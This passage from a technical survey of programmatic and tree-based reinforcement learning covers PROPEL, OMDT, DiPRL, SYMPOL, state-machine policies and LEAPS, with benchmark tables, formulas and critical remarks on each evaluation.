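On the three tracks where most networks finished, PROPEL's programs closed between a fifth and a half of the gap in lap time that NDPS had left, but they still took 19 to 46 percent longer per lap than the networks. The trees were faster than the networks on E-Road, about as fast on G-Track and 9 percent slower on Aalborg. These lap times are medians that count a crash as an infinitely long lap, so they favor policies that rarely crash, and the networks that finished were often faster than the networks' median.

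PROPEL's largest improvement is in reliability, but it had the advantage of starting from a hand-written controller that never crashed, while the DDPG networks in the table started from random weights. Verma and colleagues also tried starting PROPEL from the DDPG networks. The resulting programs and trees crashed in 17 of 25 runs on Ruudskogen and 23 of 25 on Alpine 2, exactly as often as the networks. The trees also failed in more than half of the runs on Aalborg. On G-Track, the programs still lapped in 97.76 seconds, about ten seconds faster than NDPS. Much of PROPEL's speed therefore seems to come from the alternation, and much of its reliability from the hand-written controller.

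Two textbook tasks support the first half of that explanation, because there the hand-written controllers were poor:

| Task (higher is better) | Hand-written | Neural network (DDPG) | NDPS | VIPER | PROPEL, programs | PROPEL, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 0.59 | 97.16 | 66.98 | 64.86 | 95.63 | 96.56 |
| Pendulum | -875.53 | -132.70 | -435.71 | -394.11 | -187.71 | -139.09 |

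PROPEL almost eliminated the imitation gap in MountainCar. In Pendulum, the gap was 303 points for NDPS, 55 for PROPEL's programs, and 6 for its trees.

### Transfer between tracks

Verma and colleagues then ran each policy on the four tracks it had not trained on. Each entry gives the median lap time of PROPEL's programs, then that of the networks.

| Trained on | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine 2 |
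|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | – | 124 / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| E-Road | 102 / 92 | – | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| Aalborg | 201 / 91 | 228 / crash | – | 217 / crash | crash / crash |
| Ruudskogen | 131 / crash | 135 / crash | crash / crash | – | crash / crash |
| Alpine 2 | 222 / crash | 231 / crash | 184 / crash | crash / crash | – |

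The programs usually finished the test track in 10 of the 20 combinations of training and test track, PROPEL's trees in 5 and the networks in 2. But most networks trained on Ruudskogen and Alpine 2 could not complete even those tracks, so their failures elsewhere are weak evidence about transfer. Without those two training tracks, the programs succeeded in 5 of 12 combinations and the networks in 2. This result is much weaker than that of the 2018 experiment, in which every program finished every new track.

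Speed again complicates the comparison, since the programs from Aalborg took more than twice as long on G-Track as the networks from Aalborg.

### Computing the best small tree

The most direct way to avoid imitation is to compute the tree with the highest return. Vos and Verwer showed how to do this for small decision processes whose transition probabilities are fully known. Their method, OMDT (optimal MDP decision trees), relies on a standard way of writing the task as a linear program. Let $x_{s,a}$ be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, $r(s,a)$ the expected reward, $p_0(s)$ the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s\mid s',a)$ the probability of moving from $s'$ to $s$. The task is then to maximize

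$$\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,r(s,a)$$

subject to, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a x_{s,a}=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}P(s\mid s',a)\,x_{s',a}$$

The second line requires the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it. OMDT then adds yes-or-no variables that describe a tree. Each node must have one input and one threshold, each leaf must have one action, and $x_{s,a}$ must be zero unless the tree takes action $a$ in state $s$. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial solvers exist. The solver improves its best tree while lowering an upper limit on what any tree of that size could achieve. When the best tree's performance reaches that limit, the solver has proved the tree optimal.

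Vos and Verwer tested trees with at most seven questions on 13 tasks, with a two-hour limit. They gave VIPER a perfect teacher, so a weak teacher can't explain VIPER's losses. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 1 matches the best policy of any size.

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT | Time to prove optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery ice, 4 × 4 grid | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 2 s |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 50 s |
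| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 408 s |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | -0.10 | 0.52 | over 2 hours |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | over 2 hours |

OMDT matched or beat VIPER in 11 of the 13 tasks, came close to the best unrestricted policy in 8, and proved its tree optimal in 7. In a three-dimensional navigation task, OMDT's tree gets the same return as the best policy with 7 questions, while a tree that copies that policy exactly needs 68. So for small problems, the first part of the imitation gap is often close to zero.

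Some of VIPER's losses come from the way it builds trees rather than from imitation. In the XOR task, the right action depends on a combination of two conditions, and neither is informative alone. CART, the tree-building method inside VIPER, adds one test at a time, so it has no good first test to add.

OMDT's main weakness is scale, as the tic-tac-toe result shows. The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into rounds. Each round computes the long-run value of every state under the current tree, then finds the best tree for those values. The solver branches only on the variables that describe the tree, not on those for every state. Xiong and colleagues report a speedup of about ten times. In exchange, *SPOT* guarantees only that each round's tree is optimal for the current values,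 not that the final tree is optimal for the whole problem.

Both methods need the full transition table, which is rarely available for a robot or a video game. Imitation needs only a simulator, and it remains in use. In 2026, Ringer and Tokic extracted trees from trained networks and pruned the trees to make them easier to read.

### Making program structure differentiable

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, found a way to train programs by policy gradient, the family of methods that adjust a policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the estimated return. Their method, π-PRL, uses a small grammar:

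```
E := C  |  if B then C else E
B := c0 + c1 * x1 + ... + cn * xn > 0
```

`C` is a controller, and each condition `B` compares a weighted sum of the inputs with zero. An ordinary if-statement jumps from one branch to the other, which gives a gradient nothing to follow. Qiu and Zhu replace the jump with a blend, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

$$\text{if } B \text{ then } C \text{ else } E\ \approx\ \sigma(B)\cdot C+(1-\sigma(B))\cdot E$$

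If the weighted sum is 2, the first branch gets a weight of 0.88. With branches that output 1 and -1, the action is 0.88 - 0.12 = 0.76. A small change in any coefficient now changes the action slightly.

π-PRL treats the choice of program structure in the same way. Wherever the grammar allows either a single controller or another if-statement, the policy computes both and takes a weighted average of their outputs. Training alternates between adjusting the constants inside the programs and adjusting the weights on the alternatives. At the end, π-PRL keeps the alternative with the largest weight at each point and trains the constants of the remaining program a little longer.

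Qiu and Zhu tested the method on four simulated robot tasks. The controllers in these programs mix basic skills, such as "walk up" or "jump", each of which is a neural network they had trained beforehand. Each number is the final distance from the goal as a share of the starting distance, so lower is better. The neural policy combines the same skills and serves as the teacher for the imitating programs. Depth is the average depth of the π-PRL program's syntax tree.

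| Task | Neural policy | π-PRL | Imitating program | π-PRL without skills | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, cross-shaped maze | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 4.75 |
| Four-legged robot, random goal | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 5.30 |
| Running robot, hurdles | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 3.10 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 3.50 |

Programs trained directly for reward roughly matched or beat the neural policy, but programs trained to imitate a teacher did worse than that teacher in every task. The next-to-last column shows how much the neural skills contribute, since with linear formulas as controllers instead, the robots in the first two tasks barely got closer to the goal.

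These programs are therefore readable only at the top level. The published maze program has three branches, and the first mixes 95 percent "up" with 5 percent "left". The program's two conditions each weight six quantities, including an angle and a distance. To explain the program, Qiu and Zhu plotted which branch is active in each part of the maze.

### The loss when a smooth program becomes discrete

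Blending helps training, but the average of several programs isn't a program anyone can read. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) measured π-PRL's return after it picks one structure and turns its conditions into yes-or-no tests. In the cross-shaped maze, the return fell from 363 to -506, and further training raised it only to -224. Qiu and Zhu's final programs kept the blended if-statements, which may explain why they reported much better results.

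Hu and colleagues relate the loss to the share $m$ of the total weight that belongs to the deleted structures. If $\tilde\pi$ is the extracted program, $\pi$ the blended policy and $\Delta$ the largest difference in value between deleted and kept structures, then

$$|R(\tilde\pi)-R(\pi)|\le\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}\,m,\qquad m\le H=-\sum_d p_d\log p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the weight on the structure of depth $d$, since each depth in this grammar allows only one structure. $H$ is the entropy, which measures how widely the weight is spread. If two structures have weights of 70 and 30 percent, the entropy is 0.61, and keeping only the first deletes 30 percent of the policy. At 99 and 1 percent, the entropy is 0.06, and keeping only the first deletes 1 percent.

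DiPRL therefore adds an entropy penalty to π-PRL's training. The penalty grows while entropy is above a small target and shrinks while entropy is below it, so the policy can explore several structures early and settles on one later. If the target is zero, the policy settles too soon. In a game where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the average score was 0.61 with a target of zero and 0.95 with the small positive target.

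The table shows averages over three seeds. PPO is the neural policy and the teacher for VIPER. The last column gives the average depth of DiPRL's programs. Higher is better in the first five tasks, but the last four show the distance from the goal, so lower is better.

| Task | PPO | VIPER | π-PRL | DiPRL | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 4.67 |
| Acrobot | -62.6 | -67.8 | -89.4 | -79.9 | 4.33 |
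| MountainCar | -98.6 | -97.1 | -171.8 | -110.8 | 3.67 |
| Key and door | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 4.67 |
| Moon landing | 283 | 164 | 257 | 260 | 4.33 |
| Hurdles (distance) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 1.67 |
| Pushing (distance) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 2.33 |
| Random goal (distance) | 3.80 | 2.93 | 2.35 | 0.99 | 3.33 |
| Cross-shaped maze (distance) | 6.65 | 8.17 | 4.43 | 1.76 | 2.67 |

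DiPRL came close to PPO in the first five tasks but did not beat it, and VIPER did better than DiPRL in Acrobot and MountainCar. DiPRL's large advantage in the robot tasks is less impressive than it looks, because Qiu and Zhu had already found that PPO fails to reach the goals there, and Hu and colleagues did not include the stronger neural policy from that earlier comparison.

The entropy penalty also applies only to the structure and not to the blending inside the conditions. In the hurdles task, π-PRL's entropy was already close to zero before extraction, yet its return still fell from 250 to -849. Nor does DiPRL always find the simplest program. A single condition is enough for a perfect score in cart-pole:

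```
if   -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity > 0
then left
else right
```

DiPRL found this program, but its cart-pole programs were nearly five levels deep on average.

### Training a hard tree directly

Soft decision trees, which blend their branches in a similar way, also lose return when they are converted to ordinary trees. An earlier approach, *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, changes the task so that testing the value of an input is itself an action. Any optimal policy for the modified task corresponds to a decision tree for the original one, but the modified task is harder to learn, so the method has been limited to very simple problems.

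*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* introduced SYMPOL, which keeps an ordinary decision tree throughout training. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every input. The node compares the input with the highest score to its threshold, using a smooth function, and rounds the result to 0 or 1. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so SYMPOL ignores it when computing gradients, a trick called a straight-through estimator. If the smooth comparison gives 0.62, the tree acts on a 1, but training adjusts the threshold as if the output had been 0.62. These gradients are approximate, but the tree that collects the reward during training is always the one that people will read.

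Trees are less stable to train than networks, because changing the question at the top can send every state down a different path. To counter this, SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as training goes on. It also uses an ordinary neural network to estimate future rewards during training, which doesn't affect readability because the finished policy is only the tree.

Marton and colleagues report that trees averaging about 50 nodes earn returns comparable to those of neural networks in most of their test environments. They contrast these with the 1,000-node trees that VIPER often produces, although VIPER can also build small trees. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on SYMPOL, reports that small VIPER trees do about as well as policies trained only to copy a network's recorded actions. For trees small enough to read, optimizing the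 return directly therefore looks more promising than improving the imitation.

### An application: scheduling a workshop

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, applied teacher-free search to job shop scheduling. Each job consists of operations that must run in a fixed order on particular machines, and the goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules, such as starting the operation with the shortest processing time. A program from their method, ProRL, chooses which of five such rules to apply at each step:

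```
if   1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0
then most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0
then least operations remaining
else shortest processing time
```

AM and AO are the shares of available machines and operations. The other three inputs measure the balance of machine loads (LD), remaining job times (JD) and shortest remaining operations (ST). ProRL makes random changes to the program's structure, fits the coefficients of each candidate with Bayesian optimization, and keeps the best program. Programs have a maximum depth of four.

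The table shows the percentage by which the schedules take longer than the best known ones. The neural selector uses PPO to choose among the same five rules. The neural scheduler samples complete schedules, and CP-SAT is a conventional solver given an hour per problem.

| Benchmark, jobs × machines | Best single rule | Neural selector | ProRL | Neural scheduler | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
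| DMU, 20 × 15 | 22.8 | 23.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 1.8 |
| TA, 15 × 15 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 0.02 |
| TA, 50 × 20 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| TA, 100 × 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

ProRL beat the neural selector in all 16 groups of problems from these two benchmarks, even when it trained for 100 episodes and the selector for 10,000. Hu and colleagues suggest that the selector did worse because its only reward comes at the end of a schedule, whereas ProRL needs only the final result. The neural scheduler beat ProRL in 12 of the 16 groups, and ProRL won only in groups with at least 50 jobs.

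ProRL trained a separate program for each problem, using up to 10,000 trial schedules and about 22 minutes of computation. Part of its advantage over the fixed rules may come from trying many schedules for the same problem and keeping the best. A factory that wants one readable policy for next month's orders would need a program that also works on problems it was not trained on, and these results don't measure that.

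## 2020 and 2021: programs with loops and a learned space of programs

Most of the policies described so far choose an action from the latest sensor readings, with little or no other memory. That is enough to steer a car or balance a pole, but some tasks require repeating a routine as many times as needed. Two methods from 2020 and 2021 learn policies that can do so. One produces small state machines, and the other, LEAPS, produces Karel programs with loops.

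### Why a staircase needs memory

Suppose a Karel robot has to climb a staircase to a marker at the top. One line of code is enough:

```
WHILE ( noMarkersPresent ) ( turnLeft ; move ; turnRight ; move )
```

The robot starts on a step, facing the next one. It turns to face up, moves up one cell, turns back to face right and moves onto the next step. The same four actions work for a staircase of any length. At each point in the loop, the robot has these perceptions:

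| Point in the loop | Front | Left | Right | Action needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a step, facing right | blocked | clear | blocked | turnLeft |
| On a step, facing up | clear | clear | blocked | move |
| One cell higher, facing up | clear | clear | clear | turnRight |
| One cell higher, facing right | clear | clear | clear | move |

The perceptions in the last two rows are identical, but the robot needs a different action in each. A decision tree has to choose the same action both times. If it chooses `turnRight`, the robot spins forever, and if it chooses `move`, the robot walks up into the air. No other tree can solve the problem, because the robot always enters that cell facing up and has to leave it facing right. The program can solve it because it is at a different point in its loop in each situation.

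### A state machine that leaves a parking space

In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) gave policies a memory by writing them as state machines. Each mode has an action function, which computes an action from the current observation and can be as simple as a constant. For each pair of modes, a switching condition determines when the policy moves from one to the other.

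In their main example, a car has to get out of a tight space between two parked cars. An action consists of a velocity and a steering angle. The learned policy has three working modes:

```
start:   go to mode 1
mode 1:  velocity  2.4, steering  0.35     (forward and left)
         if x <= -1.13          go to mode 3
         if front gap <= 0.31   go to mode 2
mode 2:  velocity -2.0, steering -0.09     (backward and right)
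         if rear gap <= 0.33    go to mode 1
mode 3:  velocity  1.6, steering -0.35     (forward and right)
         if angle <= 1.58       stop
```

The car alternates between modes 1 and 2 until its sideways position *x* is far enough out to clear the car in front. Mode 3 then straightens the car. Its final angle is 1.58 radians, which is about 90 degrees, or parallel to the lane.

The policy doesn't fix the number of maneuvers. If the car starts at *x* = 0 and each cycle moves it 0.4 units sideways, it needs three cycles. In a tighter space where each cycle moves it only 0.1 units, it needs twelve, and the same policy carries them out. Inala and colleagues call this inductive generalization, meaning that a policy learned from situations with few repetitions also works in situations that need many.

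### A teacher that adapts to its student

State machines are hard to learn because a small change to one threshold can alter the whole sequence of modes. When Inala and colleagues optimized the machine's constants directly, it did poorly even in the training situations. They therefore used a teacher, which was a set of plans rather than a neural network, with one plan for each of several starting states. A plan is a fixed list of actions and durations, such as "forward and left for two seconds, then backward and right for one". Because a plan has no loops or conditions and the equations of the car's motion are known, gradient methods can find a good one fairly easily.

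Each plan works for only one starting state, and plans for different starting states may have too little in common for one state machine to reproduce them all. The method, called adaptive teaching, deals with this by alternating between two steps:

$$\text{Teacher:}\quad \tau_k=\arg\max_{\tau}\ \big[\lambda R(\tau)+\log p(\tau\mid\pi,x_k)\big]$$

$$\text{Student:}\quad \pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_k \log p(\tau_k\mid\pi,x_k)$$

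Here $\tau_k$ is the plan for starting state $x_k$, $R$ is its reward, and $p(\tau\mid\pi,x_k)$ is the probability that the current state machine $\pi$ would follow that plan. The teacher looks for plans that earn a high reward and are close to what the student already does, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. The student then adjusts its constants to make the teacher's plans as probable as possible.

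Suppose the plan from one starting state steers at 0.35 while driving forward and the plan from another steers at 0.21. A mode with a constant steering angle can't match both, so the student uses the average, 0.28. In the next round, the teacher favors plans that steer at about 0.28 from both starting states, if those plans still work. The student also has to replace durations with conditions. If the car drives forward for two seconds in one plan and one second in the other, no single duration fits both, but both movements may end when the front gap is about 0.3.

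The plans don't come with labels showing which parts belong to the same mode, so the student alternates between estimating the probability that each part belongs to each mode and refitting each mode to the parts that probably belong to it. In one published example, the teacher's plans earned the highest possible reward, 0, from two starting states. The state machine earned -0.30 and -0.36 after the first round, and -0.15 and -0.04 after the second.

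PROPEL (2019) also keeps its teacher close to the program, by limiting how far a network can correct the program. But PROPEL's programs have no internal state, so they only need to match individual actions, while adaptive teaching has to match whole sequences, including when the mode changes.

### Tests of the state machines

Inala and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks. The test conditions differed from those in training, for example with narrower parking spaces, longer obstacle courses for a quadcopter or different pendulum masses. The score was the share of 1,000 runs that reached the goal safely. The state machine succeeded in every test run on four tasks. On the two quadcopter tasks, it crashed in some runs, but only near the end of the course. No state machine needed more than four modes.

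Neural networks trained with PPO mostly did well in training and poorly in the tests, although they did well in both with the pendulum and a swimming robot. Networks with a memory often did poorly even in training. Training the parking network on a wider range of gaps helped at first, but its performance then declined because it no longer mastered the training situations.

These results show what the method can achieve but not how reliably, because Inala and colleagues trained five policies with each method and reported only the one that did best in training. Rajabpour and colleagues later retested the parking task and found that both state machines and networks struggled with it. The state machines also had an advantage over PPO because their teacher used the equations of motion, which PPO did not use.

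The parking policy is easy to adjust by hand. Inala and colleagues raised the steering angle in mode 1 to its maximum of 0.5 and lowered both gap thresholds to 0.1, so that the car uses more of the space. A neural network has no single parameter that sets how close the car gets to the one in front.

The method doesn't suit tasks that need many modes, because the number of ways to connect them grows exponentially. *Program Machine Policy* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) later addressed long tasks by making each mode a readable program instead of a simple action function.

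### LEAPS: from programs to vectors

A Karel program can express more varied behavior than a small state machine, but it is very hard to find by trial and error. Trivedi and colleagues demonstrated this difficulty with a network that writes a program one token (a single symbol, such as `WHILE` or `move`) at a time and is rewarded according to how well the program performs. The network rarely wrote loops or conditions and instead produced long lists of actions. They suspect this happens because actions bring some reward early in training.

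LEAPS (Learning Embeddings for Latent Program Synthesis) has two stages. The first learns a latent program space, in which each vector of 256 numbers represents a program. The second searches this space for a program that earns a high return on a particular task. The first stage uses no tasks or task rewards, so the same space can serve many tasks. LEAPS also needs no neural teacher.

Stage one uses 50,000 different Karel programs, generated by applying the grammar's rules at random, with 35,000 for training and 7,500 each for validation and testing. They average 17.9 tokens, and the longest has 44. Trivedi and colleagues ran each program from ten random starting states and checked that these runs covered every branch. They stopped each run after 100 steps because some random programs never end.

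The model is a variational autoencoder. One network, the encoder, maps a program to a probability distribution over vectors. A second network, the decoder, is trained to reconstruct the program from a vector sampled at random from that distribution. The random sampling discourages gaps between programs where vectors would decode to nonsense. A syntax checker blocks every token that would break the grammar, so every vector decodes to a grammatical program.

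### Three training losses

The training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses, each of which organizes the space in a different way.

**Reconstructing the text.** If $\rho$ is the program, $z$ its vector, $q$ the encoder and $p$ the decoder, this loss is

$$L_P=-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\rho)}\big[\log p(\rho\mid z)\big]+\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid\rho)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is small when the decoder gives the original program a high probability. If the decoder gives each token of a ten-token program a probability of 0.9, the whole program has a probability of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and this term is about 1.05. The second term keeps the distributions of vectors close to a standard normal distribution. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term.

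**Matching the behavior.** The text loss penalizes a decoder that writes `move ; move` instead of its alias `REPEAT 2 ( move )`, and it doesn't encourage the model to place the two close together. LEAPS therefore also runs the original and the reconstructed program from the same starting states and rewards the decoder for

$$R_{\text{mat}}=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the first } t \text{ actions of both programs agree}\big]$$

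where $N$ is the number of actions in the longer run, and the bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. If the original program produces `move, move, turnLeft, move` and the reconstruction produces `move, move, turnRight, move`, the reward is 2/4 = 0.5. The matching fourth action doesn't count because it comes after the first difference. The two versions of "move twice" earn the full reward of 1.

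Running a program gives no gradient, so LEAPS uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The decoder samples programs, and training makes the tokens in those that earn higher reward more likely.

**Predicting the actions from the vector.** A third network receives the vector and the current state of the grid, and predicts the program's next action. If $a_t$ is the action the program takes in state $s_t$, the loss is essentially

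$$L_L=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t\mid z,s_t)\Big]$$

Two programs that behave alike require the same predictions, which encourages the encoder to give them similar vectors. Unlike the behavior reward, this loss provides an ordinary gradient that reaches the encoder directly. After training, the network predicted 96.5 percent of individual actions and 91.3 percent of complete action sequences correctly. LEAPS uses this network only to shape the space, and the final policy is always a program.

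### Searching with the cross-entropy method

Even with a good space, the return has no useful gradient, because the decoder turns each vector into discrete tokens. LEAPS therefore uses the cross-entropy method, which needs only the return of each candidate:

1. Choose a vector as the center of the search.
2. Create a group of candidates by adding random noise to the center.
3. Decode each candidate into a program and measure the program's return.
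4. Keep the best candidates, called the elites.
5. Move the center to the average of the elites, weighted by their returns, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers instead of 256 and the task was to put a marker in each corner of a room, with 0.25 points per corner. The current center is (1.0, 2.0), and LEAPS tests five candidates:

| Candidate | Return | Elite? |
|---|---|---|
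| (1.4, 2.2) | 0.75 | yes |
| (1.0, 2.6) | 0.25 | yes |
| (0.8, 1.5) | 0 | no |
| (0.5, 2.1) | 0 | no |
| (1.3, 1.6) | 0 | no |

The elites have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the new center is

$$0.75\times(1.4,\,2.2)+0.25\times(1.0,\,2.6)=(1.3,\,2.3)$$

The next five candidates lie around this point, closer to the program that reached three corners. The search works only if nearby vectors tend to produce programs with similar behavior, which is the purpose of the two behavior losses. It also needs at least one candidate to earn some reward, because five scores of zero would give no information about where to search next.

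In the experiments, each group had 16 to 64 candidates, of which 5 to 20 percent were elites. The search stopped when it had found a program with the maximum return in ten successive iterations, or after 1,000 iterations.

### The six Karel tasks

Trivedi and colleagues designed six tasks, which later papers have used repeatedly:

| Task | Grid | Goal | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 12 × 12 | Climb the stairs to a marker | 1 for reaching it, -1 for leaving the stairs |
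| FourCorner | 12 × 12 | Put a marker in each corner | Share of corners marked |
| TopOff | 12 × 12 | Add a marker to each marked cell in the bottom row, then stop in the last cell | Progress along the row before the first mistake, plus a bonus for the last cell |
| Maze | 8 × 8 | Find a marker in a random maze | 1 for finding it |
| CleanHouse | 14 × 22 | Collect ten markers lying next to walls in an apartment | Share of markers collected |
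| Harvester | 8 × 8 | Collect a marker from every cell | Share of markers collected |

In tasks that involve placing markers, putting one in the wrong place reduces the return to zero. Otherwise, a robot could score well by dropping markers everywhere.

The next table gives the average return over five random seeds. One of the networks received the whole grid, while the other had a memory but received only the perceptions available to a Karel program. The direct writer is the network that writes programs token by token.

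| Task | Network, whole grid | Network, perceptions | VIPER | Direct writer | LEAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| TopOff | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Harvester | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

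LEAPS had the highest return, or tied for it, in five of the six tasks. VIPER scored 0.02 in StairClimber, as expected for a tree given the table of perceptions above. The network with a memory could in principle have learned the four-step loop, but it scored only 0.13. Networks first trained on the other Karel tasks generally did no better, and neither did networks that combined short action sequences learned from the same random programs.

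LEAPS beats every alternative by a wide margin only in TopOff. In FourCorner, its returns varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.40) that its lead of 0.05 over VIPER means little. Its score of 0.18 in CleanHouse corresponds to fewer than two of the ten markers. Trivedi and colleagues report that LEAPS cleaned one room, which was more than the neural policy did.

In Harvester, the network given the whole grid as input collected twice as many markers as LEAPS (0.90 versus 0.45). A compact solution needs nested loops, and the one Trivedi and colleagues wrote by hand is still longer and more complex than most of the random programs used to train LEAPS. LEAPS instead produced a list of actions with no loops.

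The number of environment steps also differed. The networks trained for two million steps. A full LEAPS search in FourCorner can test 64 programs in each of 1,000 iterations, or 640,000 rollouts if each program runs from ten starting states. That is more than two million steps even if each rollout lasts only four steps. An easy search can be much shorter. One for StairClimber reached its final program after a little over 20 iterations, or roughly 7,000 rollouts. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) reports that a decision transformer, a type of sequence model, achieved returns competitive with those of LEAPS on the Karel tasks and was more sample-efficient.

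### What each part of LEAPS contributes

To test the three losses, Trivedi and colleagues took four programs that were not in the training data and had LEAPS search for programs that behave the same way. The maximum score is 1.1, including a bonus of 0.1 for correct grammar. The last column measures how smooth the space is, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how well a program's behavior matches that of its ten nearest neighbors.

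| Version | Average of four programs | Most complex program | Match with neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writer | 0.56 | 0.16 | – |
| Text loss only | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Text and behavior | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Text and action prediction | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| All three losses (LEAPS) | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| LEAPS, best of 64 random vectors | 0.58 | 0.37 | – |

Both behavior losses help, and the combination works best. Only action prediction makes the space smoother, and only slightly. Even in the full version, a program and its neighbors diverge after only about a quarter of a run, so a small step in the space often changes the behavior considerably. The test covers just four programs, and Trivedi and colleagues did not report how the versions with fewer losses perform on the six tasks.

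The last row shows only that 64 random programs are far too few. It doesn't show that the cross-entropy method is better than random sampling, because a full search can test tens of thousands of programs.

The loops in LEAPS programs come partly from the limit on program length, which is normally 45 tokens. When Trivedi and colleagues raised the limit to 100, the programs for TopOff, FourCorner and Harvester became very long and repeated the same actions instead of using loops.

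### Larger grids and new layouts

Trivedi and colleagues then ran the policies on grids of 100 by 100 cells without further training. The convolutional network in this table receives the whole grid and can process grids of any size. Each entry gives the return on the original grid, then on the large one.

| Task | Network, perceptions | Convolutional network | VIPER | LEAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
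| StairClimber | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → -0.20 | 0.02 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 0.04 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.69 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.45 → 0.45 |
| TopOff | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.30 → 0.03 | 0.81 → 0.21 |
| Harvester | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.46 → 0.02 | 0.51 → 0.04 | 0.45 → 0.00 |

The original whole-grid network can't process a larger grid, so Trivedi and colleagues retrained it on the large grids. The retrained network scored almost nothing, but that score measures learning on a large grid rather than generalization to one.

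The programs for StairClimber and Maze performed as well on larger grids, while the networks that had mastered these tasks on small grids failed almost completely. But LEAPS did badly in TopOff and Harvester. The bottom row in TopOff has three markers on average, and LEAPS wrote a program that adds a marker three times and then stops. That is nearly enough for a short row but not for one with many more markers. The Harvester program, which has no loops, has the same problem. A program generalizes to a larger grid only if its loops cover the part of the task that grows, and using a language with loops doesn't guarantee this. Rajabpour and colleagues later challenged the finding that networks fail on large grids by training simpler networks that handled them in several of these tasks.

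Another experiment kept the grid size the same but limited the starting layouts used in training. When trained on 5 percent of TopOff's 512 possible layouts, about 26, LEAPS scored 0.67 on the full set, compared with 0.28 for VIPER and 0.26 or less for the networks. But programs can also depend too heavily on their training layouts. In Harvester, LEAPS scored 0.50 when trained on a quarter of the layouts but only 0.01 when trained on 5 percent, while VIPER scored 0.44 with the same 5 percent.

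### Two assumptions

One of the two assumptions that Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge is that LEAPS has access to a program executor, software that can run any program in the environment, check the program's conditions about the surroundings and carry out its actions. In Karel, checking `frontIsClear` is a simple lookup. On a real robot, someone has to build a system that checks the same condition using camera images or distance sensors, and its errors would affect every program.

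LEAPS also needs random training programs whose behavior is at least remotely related to the task. It did poorly on Harvester, whose solution is more complex than most of these programs. FourCorner may be another example. In one failed search on that task, a correct program lay far from where the search began, which Trivedi and colleagues suggest made it harder to find. They propose generating more complex training programs or using a richer language. Carvalho and colleagues later questioned whether the learned space was needed, after a simple search that edits programs directly did at least as well as LEAPS on all six tasks.

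## From 2023: searching the language directly

In *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs*, Liu, Hu and colleagues tried to overcome the limited length of LEAPS programs by joining several decoded programs. A year later, Carvalho and colleagues showed that a very simple search that edits the program itself does better on the harder Karel tasks than both LEAPS and the method of Liu, Hu and colleagues.

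### HPRL: a chain of short programs

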